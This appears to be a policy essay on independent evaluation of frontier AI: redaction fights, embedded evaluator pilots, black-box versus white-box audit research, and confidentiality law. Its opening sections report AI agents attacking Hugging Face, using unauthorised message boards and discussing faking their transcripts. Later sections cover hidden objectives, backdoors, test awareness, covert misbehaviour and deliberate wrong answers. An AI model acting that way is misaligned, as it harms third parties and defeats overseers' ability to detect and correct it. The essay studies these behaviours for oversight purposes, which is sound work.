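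The first six questions closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators did not look at whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs were also out of scope.

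OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the software that later hosted the message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Those dates are sensible for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had also said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine either.

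OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days in its offices, but it invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, which brought the total to about 1,300. Every transcript included the agent's raw reasoning. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

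The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They also could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for whatever they needed. OpenAI had promised only two days at first, and they say the later batches of data greatly strengthened the report.

The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models because nobody could read that many transcripts in six days. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and OpenAI eventually raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysis depended heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators discuss this weakness openly.

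OpenAI agreed from the start that the report could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where a redaction had occurred. Except where the report notes otherwise, the evaluators write, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." OpenAI may therefore have removed other information that the evaluators considered unimportant to their conclusions, and readers have to trust that judgement.

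The private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, for what the authors call "IP reasons". The authors paraphrased other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, some figures on transcript length, and part of some agents' names.

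Information about how OpenAI trained an unreleased model could easily be a trade secret. The argument for the thirty-excerpt limit is weaker, because a rival could not learn much by training a model on another seventy short passages, although the exact wording might give an expert clues about OpenAI's methods. The evaluators sometimes weren't sure what an agent meant, and a reader who has only their paraphrase of an ambiguous passage can't work out a different interpretation. But the evaluators could still tell readers what the agents had done and quote many striking passages, including some in which agents discussed faking their own transcripts.

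OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrecy, and the authors changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They write that this concern and their working relationship with OpenAI "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive claims.

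This admission is unusually candid, and the same pressure probably affects other evaluators who have not acknowledged it. The pressure would remain even if the contract gave the developer no right to redact, because the developer could decline to invite the evaluator again. However, the investigators got access to an embarrassing incident while OpenAI was still investigating it, and they published an unflattering account.

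### The September pledges and the talks that followed

A few weeks later, both companies made much broader promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic had also pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

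On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings might reveal trade secrets. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies also worried that embedded evaluators could take confidential information to rivals.

One of the two sources described possible precautions, such as having laboratory employees watch the evaluators as they worked, or preventing an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An observer might stop someone from copying a file, but would also hear the evaluators' first suspicions, and other employees might talk less freely with a colleague in the room. If a ban on simultaneous work applied only to individuals, METR could send different staff to Anthropic and OpenAI,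 but if it applied to organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies, and few other groups have the same experience.

Another source told Reuters that the information a laboratory considers most valuable can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks, and that this had led to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said the report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that with new firms it kept the right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers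 when it had made large cuts.

Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story. A company with the right to sign off on a report can block it, which is hard to reconcile with publishing "without editorial control". But the positions may have been changing quickly. According to Stan, the sources said that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and one said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that apparently let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan's summary of the contract is too unclear to rely on heavily, and it doesn't match the terms that evaluators have described.

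### Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR

In September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work, though it said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A company of Accenture's size won't depend on one client, but it may still want more business from Anthropic. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they have accounting standards to follow, and no comparable standards existed for embedded AI evaluators.

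On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. The team had six members, and Anthropic could not veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic supplied equipment and office space and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information is kept private because malicious people could use it, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

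Anthropic shared extensive confidential data with METR and could redact anything non-public from the two reports METR published on November 5. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that the company had set.

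The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

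Anthropic's explanation fits the legal definition of a trade secret well, because rivals would profit from learning a method that makes research much faster. But the same evidence shows how quickly AI development might become uncontrollable. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently had they been able to see it.

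METR was still able to correct an impression that Anthropic had given the public. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public learned how close the factor was to two only because an evaluator had read both versions.

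### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Besides Transluce and METR, it chose Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

Six Apollo employees will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but OpenAI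 could still object to an unfavourable finding on the ground that it contains confidential information.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this, because an engineer may be wrong about another team's project, and employees may reveal a secret in casual conversation. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo would need logs to confirm it, and OpenAI controls access to the logs. If OpenAI withheld the logs and also declined to attest to the claim, readers would learn that Apollo had asked for confirmation of something and not received it.

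METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within that run, subject to the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, since an engineer who helps a company debug its training can be very useful without being an independent check on the company.

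Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and that OpenAI ran the pilot without being legally required to, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

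Access conditions may also get worse during an assessment. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could tell the public about the change because it had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

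### The case for company review

Developers have good reasons to check a report before it comes out. An evaluator who doesn't know which training details are already public could accidentally reveal a valuable secret. Some findings could also help criminals, such as exact instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, and a report containing those should probably wait until the developer has fixed the safeguards.

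Hackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in an August update. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost in either incident, but it called them near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that works for several developers may hold secrets from all of them, which makes it a more attractive target.

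METR had already taken its own precautions, including six levels of confidentiality, which it described in February (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures protect secrets during the evaluation, but they don't determine what the final report should include.

The best argument for giving developers a right to redact reports is that it allows evaluators to see more. A developer that can remove a secret from the report has less reason to hide it from the evaluator. OpenAI might not have given METR 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning if METR had been free to publish all of them.

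Evaluators have also published serious criticism under these terms. In a May 2026 review, for which it had also seen non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In an earlier review, however, METR (2025) judged that the redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models were justified on balance, and that the public version accurately showed where they were.

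### The case against it

Critics object that the company being evaluated decides what counts as confidential. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, and may not invite back one that argues over every redaction. METR's own accounts of its judgement calls show that this concern has some basis in practice.

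Redactions also make it harder for readers to judge the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy safety practices that work, and scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could form their own views. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from one too friendly to the company.

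Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, although its authors did not publish their code or the prompts they gave their analysis agents. Cotra writes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report should be about as good as the authors' own. The same is clearly not true of METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic.

Cotra and Anthropic disagree partly because they want different things from publication. Cotra points out that developers learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult, and wants those documents to be detailed enough for competitors to use. Anthropic redacted METR's report so that competitors would not learn how to move faster. Both aims are reasonable when safety methods are separate from methods for improving capabilities. For example, a developer could publish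 how it monitors its agents without revealing how it trained them. But there may be no clean way to separate the two in a study of how quickly AI is improving AI.

### Which restrictions protect trade secrets

The companies and evaluators have given different reasons for different restrictions.

| Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Thirty excerpts of raw reasoning in the Hugging Face report | Intellectual property |
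| No details of how OpenAI trained the main model in that attack | Intellectual property |
| Removal of most of METR's best evidence on acceleration at Anthropic | Confidential information that could speed up other developers |
| Observers, and a ban on working at two laboratories at once (both under discussion in October) | Preventing leaks of intellectual property |
| OpenAI's approval of Transluce's staff | Security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
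| Anthropic's right to sign off on reports by new evaluators | New evaluators are still learning how its models work |
| Silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report | Good relationships with the companies |
| No published results on internal-only models in Transluce's pilot | None in Transluce's announcement |

The term "intellectual property" is vague when a developer cites it to keep training details out of a report. Patents and copyright don't keep facts secret, so the developer must mostly mean trade secrets or information it would prefer not to share.

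Trade secret law gives a developer reason to insist on a duty of confidentiality and to check the report for real secrets, but not to remove information that has no value to competitors or to block a whole report because one paragraph contains a secret.

The ban on results about internal-only models is harder to classify. Information about an unreleased model's abilities may well be valuable to a rival deciding what to build next. But the ban also covers a finding that such a model lied to the people testing it. Transluce could report that without giving any scores or saying how OpenAI trained the model. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the public may need findings about these models most.

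A narrower clause could limit redactions to listed categories, such as training methods, computing power and unfixed security flaws, and require the developer to explain how publishing each redacted detail would help a competitor or an attacker. Some evaluators have started to propose minimum conditions for their work, and Transluce will use one of these standards to document the conditions of its pilot. Someone would still have to settle disagreements. In *Pickett*, a judge whom neither side had chosen decided how much an outside expert could see. Transluce can take its objections only as far as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

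## What evaluators cannot find out when access is limited

Limited access can stop an evaluator from finding a problem at all, so the report has no gap for readers to notice, as it might if a finding had been redacted. How much this matters depends on the question. Experiments suggest that outsiders can measure some problems almost as well from a model's answers as from its internals, but that other problems barely show in the answers.

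### The argument against relying on black-box tests

Much of the later work builds on or disputes the argument Casper, Ezell and colleagues made in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access.

An evaluator who sends a model a million prompts and finds no failure knows only that the model handled those prompts safely. The number of possible prompts is far larger, so black-box testing can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out. The evaluator also has to guess which prompts would reveal a fault. A developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

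White-box access lets an evaluator search more effectively for harmful behaviour. The evaluator can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the model, and repeatedly make the changes that push it towards a harmful answer. The evaluator can also train the model further on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may be adjusting its answers to flatter users' political views. An evaluator with only black-box access would have to compare many conversations, while one with white-box access could train a classifier to guess each user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though a better classifier might still find it.

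They also want evaluators to see documents and training data. An evaluator who knows that a developer hired an unrepresentative group to produce its training examples can look for the biases that group would introduce. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the minimum an evaluator needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box access also carries less risk for the developer than deeper access and can be used with any kind of model. The paper leaves open when an evaluator needs more.

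*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, a working auditor of algorithms, rejects the argument that black-box access is insufficient for audits. On this view, an auditor's job is to decide whether a system is harming people, and finding the cause is a job for whoever repairs it. The auditor can use records of how the system treated real people instead of guessing which inputs to test. This is persuasive for a hiring or insurance algorithm already in use. But no such records exist for a model before its release, and even after release they might not include a rare catastrophic failure.

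### Three audits with different resources

Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho measured the value of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. In place of a human evaluator, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied the probe's access to the model, its number of queries, and its size, which stood in for the evaluator's computing power, and ran each combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. The model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, came next, starting with the one nearest the output.

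A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A lending model that approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women has a gap of 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large.

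Suppose an evaluator tests a yes-or-no model for discrimination by submitting n queries, half from each of two groups, and comparing the approval rates. Each rate has a variance of at most 0.25 ÷ (n/2), so the difference between them has a variance of at most 1/n and a standard error of at most 1/√n. With 4 queries the standard error can be as high as 0.5, which is too large to measure a gap of 0.10. It is at most 0.1 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. The evaluator can reach that precision without looking inside the model. Refusing white-box access therefore does little damage to a discrimination audit, but allowing only a few dozen queries could make its results too imprecise to be useful.

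**Manipulated answers.** In this task, the developer cheats by sending back the model's response to a different input from the one the evaluator submitted, such as a different loan applicant. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this and chose substitute inputs that were similar to the real ones and left the model about equally confident, but produced the opposite prediction.

The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only predictions scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and also seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference, and adding the layer nearest the input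 raised the score by another 0.05. With full access, the average score was about 0.69, including results from the smallest probes and the fewest queries. Increasing the number of queries beyond about 100 helped little.

The value of access also depended on how well the developer cheated. When the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction, they tended to get low-confidence predictions. The raw score was then enough to catch the cheating almost every time.

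The third task was to detect lies by four language models with published weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not those instructions. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to any hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts. With access to one, it scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

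From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a Mistral model, the only one where deeper layers kept improving the score. A rule that gives evaluators access to one hidden layer might therefore be enough for one developer's model but not for another's.

These results weaken the claim that evaluators always need full access, but they cover a narrow range of work. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features. The probes involved no further training of the target models and no inspection of their training data or the developer's documents, so the experiment can't show how much those kinds of access would help. The researchers also had labelled examples of lies and manipulated answers, which an evaluator facing an unfamiliar model may not have.

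### Hidden objectives and models that recognise tests

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective planted in a model. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's summary, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

This is good evidence that deep access can reveal something that black-box testing misses. The successful team had both the weights and the data, however, so the result doesn't show which part of the access mattered. The data alone might have been enough, and a developer could perhaps let an evaluator search its training data without giving access to the weights. One team's failure also doesn't prove that a more skilful or luckier team would fail.

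Models that recognise tests cause a related problem, because they may behave better during them. An evaluator with raw reasoning traces can see this recognition when it appears in the reasoning, but some models don't write it down. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the auditing organisation AVERI, cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Mentions of being in a test appeared 0.8 percent of the time, but probes of the model's internal activity found unwritten signs of awareness 6.5 percent of the time.

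Apollo and OpenAI also edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 to test whether awareness of being in a test changed its behaviour. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such thoughts in another experiment, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers couldn't have run either experiment, and might have reported roughly half the rate found without those thoughts.

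An auditor can rely on outcome tests alone only when the system treats the auditor's cases like everyone else's. Unlike a lending classifier, a frontier model may detect an audit and behave differently. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but the rule is sensible because the developer has already decided that its own staff need that access to test properly.

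### What evaluators usually get

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues describe three things a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. Information covers the training data, how the developer has set up the model for use, and the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The paper combines model access, information and time into access levels and matches these to standards in the EU's Code of Practice.

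| Level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and raw reasoning, versions without safety training, and the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also detailed test methods and the settings for tools and data | At least 20 business days |
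| AL3 | Also full internal activity and full access to the filters | Also dataset contents, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

In January 2026, evaluators often got less than the lowest level of access. They typically had black-box access, sometimes with reasoning traces, and limited information that they often couldn't verify. They also had only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* also finds that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous testing. The embedded pilots of late 2026 lasted longer and went deeper, but they covered only a few evaluators.

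Too little time can make an evaluator's other access less useful. An evaluator with five days can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but probably can't design new tests, repeat failed ones or read hundreds of pages of internal reports. More time won't always make up for shallow access. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) may be very hard to find from outside, even if the evaluator has read all the documentation.

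Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, since companies have already given outsiders many of its elements. They accept that it carries some risk. For instance, an evaluator can use next-word probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, which are a real secret, though much less valuable than the weights. Giving evaluators more time exposes no new category of secret, but it takes up the developer's staff hours and may delay a release. Trade secrets are therefore not a good reason to limit an evaluation to one week.

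### Access is not evidence

Evaluators can also have plenty of access and learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published after the big developers promised to let evaluators inspect their operations, is about how to make the results useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters because announcing that evaluators have access can reassure people before anyone has tested anything.

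In the lie-detection experiment, probes that used all the layers they were given and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on. They averaged 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. In one of these, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model deliberately picked the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes did no better than guessing on this kind, scoring 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on the Mistral model. More transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and more access had the same effect for some kinds. An evaluator who reported only the 0.99 would give readers false confidence.

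Cotra points out that developers rarely make precise, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could test, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

Casper and colleagues also conceded in 2024 that deep access is necessary for rigour but not sufficient. They asked evaluators to publish what access they had and which methods they used, and warned that a weak audit can do harm by increasing trust in an unsafe system. An evaluator who finds nothing in a week of black-box tests should state in the report how little that result rules out.

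### Which questions expose core secrets

Evaluators can answer many important safety questions without learning anything that would help a competitor build a similar model. The evidence supports roughly this division:

| Question | What the evaluator needs | Core secrets it would see |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups differently? | Many answers | None |
| Will it help with a dangerous task? | Answers, including from a version without safety training | None |
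| Does the company monitor all its AI agents and act on alerts? | Procedures, logs and interviews | Usually none |
| Does the model know when it is in a test? | Raw reasoning and internal activity | Reasoning traces and some internals |
| Does it have a hidden objective or a backdoor? | Internal activity, and perhaps training data | Weights or data, unless the developer keeps them on its own machines |
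| Did training teach it to game its tests? | Training records | Training recipe |
| How much is AI speeding up the company's research? | Internal research results | Research methods |

Black-box tests are much better at showing that a model can do a dangerous task than that it can't. If a model produces working instructions for an attack, the evaluator knows it has that ability. If the model refuses or fails, the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt, so versions without safety training are very useful. The developer can also help with a simple statement that discloses almost nothing, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

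The question about monitoring may be the most neglected. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and that some of the worst could arise while the company uses a model internally. Testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator looking into this needs a lot of non-public information, but little of it would help a rival.

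Hidden objectives are harder to check for, because the evaluator has to run calculations on the weights. Developers could allow this through a restricted interface, without giving the evaluator a copy. Such an interface would not protect the information needed to answer the last two questions in the table. To judge whether a training method taught a model to game its tests, the evaluator has to understand the method, and will still know it after the evaluation ends. The developer then has to rely on the evaluator's duty of confidence.

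## What regulators may see and whom they may tell

A developer can usually show a secret to a government agency without losing legal protection for it, because statutes require officials to keep it confidential. Some governments can also demand access that a private evaluator would have to negotiate. But the public learns only what officials decide to publish, and in 2026 the US government became much more secretive about its AI testing.

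### Officials who disclose secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal what they learn about companies in confidence. It doesn't govern trade secret lawsuits between companies. Under the current text in the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), an officer or employee who discloses protected information to an extent "not authorized by law" loses the job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both.

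The act covers much more than trade secrets, including information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". A government tester who told a journalist how a developer divides work between its research teams could break the law, even if no competitor could profit from the information.

Congress can authorise an agency to disclose trade secrets by passing a law. An agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The Court also held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a judge to stop an agency from releasing information unlawfully.

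Prosecutions of officials for leaking business secrets seem to be rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal enforcement statistics, lists two in fiscal year 2026. This may be because officials seldom leak such secrets or because prosecutors seldom pursue those who do.

The act also does nothing to stop hackers. Some laboratories won't give their weights to government testers because of the risk to their intellectual property, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications.

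### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person. The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in 2019.

Until then, courts mostly followed *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), which treated information as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington limited this test to information that companies had to hand over. The court held that anything a company supplied voluntarily was confidential if the company did not normally make it public.

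The 2019 case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a newspaper asked how much money each shop received through the food stamp program. The Department of Agriculture released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. A grocery trade group took over the case and won in the Supreme Court.

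The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* quotes the holding that commercial information is confidential at least when it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Agencies no longer have to show substantial competitive harm.

The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* has agencies ask up to three questions:

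1. Does the company customarily keep the information private? If not, it isn't confidential.
2. Did the government expressly or implicitly promise to keep it private? If so, it is confidential.
3. If the government made no promise, did it indicate that it would publish the information? If it did, the information normally isn't confidential. If it gave no indication either way, the company's own secrecy is enough.

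In *Washington Post v. Small Business Administration*, the federal trial court in Washington also declined to require a government promise in every case, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

*Argus Leader* probably matters less for voluntary AI testing than it would for compulsory reporting. The appeals court in Washington already protected voluntary submissions that a company kept private. The decision would matter more if Congress required developers to submit their safety test results. Under the old rule, an agency withholding an embarrassing result would usually have had to show that releasing it would hurt the developer's competitive position. Now the agency can begin its argument by showing that the developer never publishes such results.

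A 2016 amendment may bring back part of the old rule, because it lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects or if another law forbids disclosure. Some judges have therefore gone back to asking whether disclosure would cause commercial harm. An agency can reply that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the disclosure, and courts have not settled how the two laws interact.

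Exemption 4 applies less clearly to the government's own test results. Courts have generally held that an agency does not obtain information "from a person" when it produces the information itself. If a federal tester finds that a model can plan a cyberattack, the finding arguably belongs to the government, though the report may contain details that the developer supplied. The agency might still withhold the finding under another exemption, such as the one for classified information.

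The government can also avoid much of this argument by telling developers before a test that it will publish the score and a description of the method, and promising to protect the weights and training details. A developer that took part on those terms could not easily claim later that the score was confidential.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can request the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any additional information it needs to check whether they comply with the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline.

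Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, who must be independent of every AI provider. The article has no exception for trade secrets, so a provider can't refuse access just because the Commission might see one.

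Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse access or supply misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The power is four months old, so it is hard to judge how firmly the Commission will use it.

Article 78 imposes a duty of confidence on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including the appointed experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty has exceptions, taken from the trade secrets directive, for matters such as press freedom and revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

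Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under a separate EU regulation. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the document, a test that Exemption 4 in the US lacks. A European journalist could therefore argue that the public needs to know about a dangerous flaw even if the document describing it is commercially sensitive, although the Commission could also cite the need to protect its investigations.

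### When developers must use outside evaluators

Evaluators chosen by the developers will probably do most outside testing in the EU. Developers that sign the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing them internally. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they see.

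The Code lets a developer do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to an earlier model that has already gone through a risk assessment. The developer can also do without them if it looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any.

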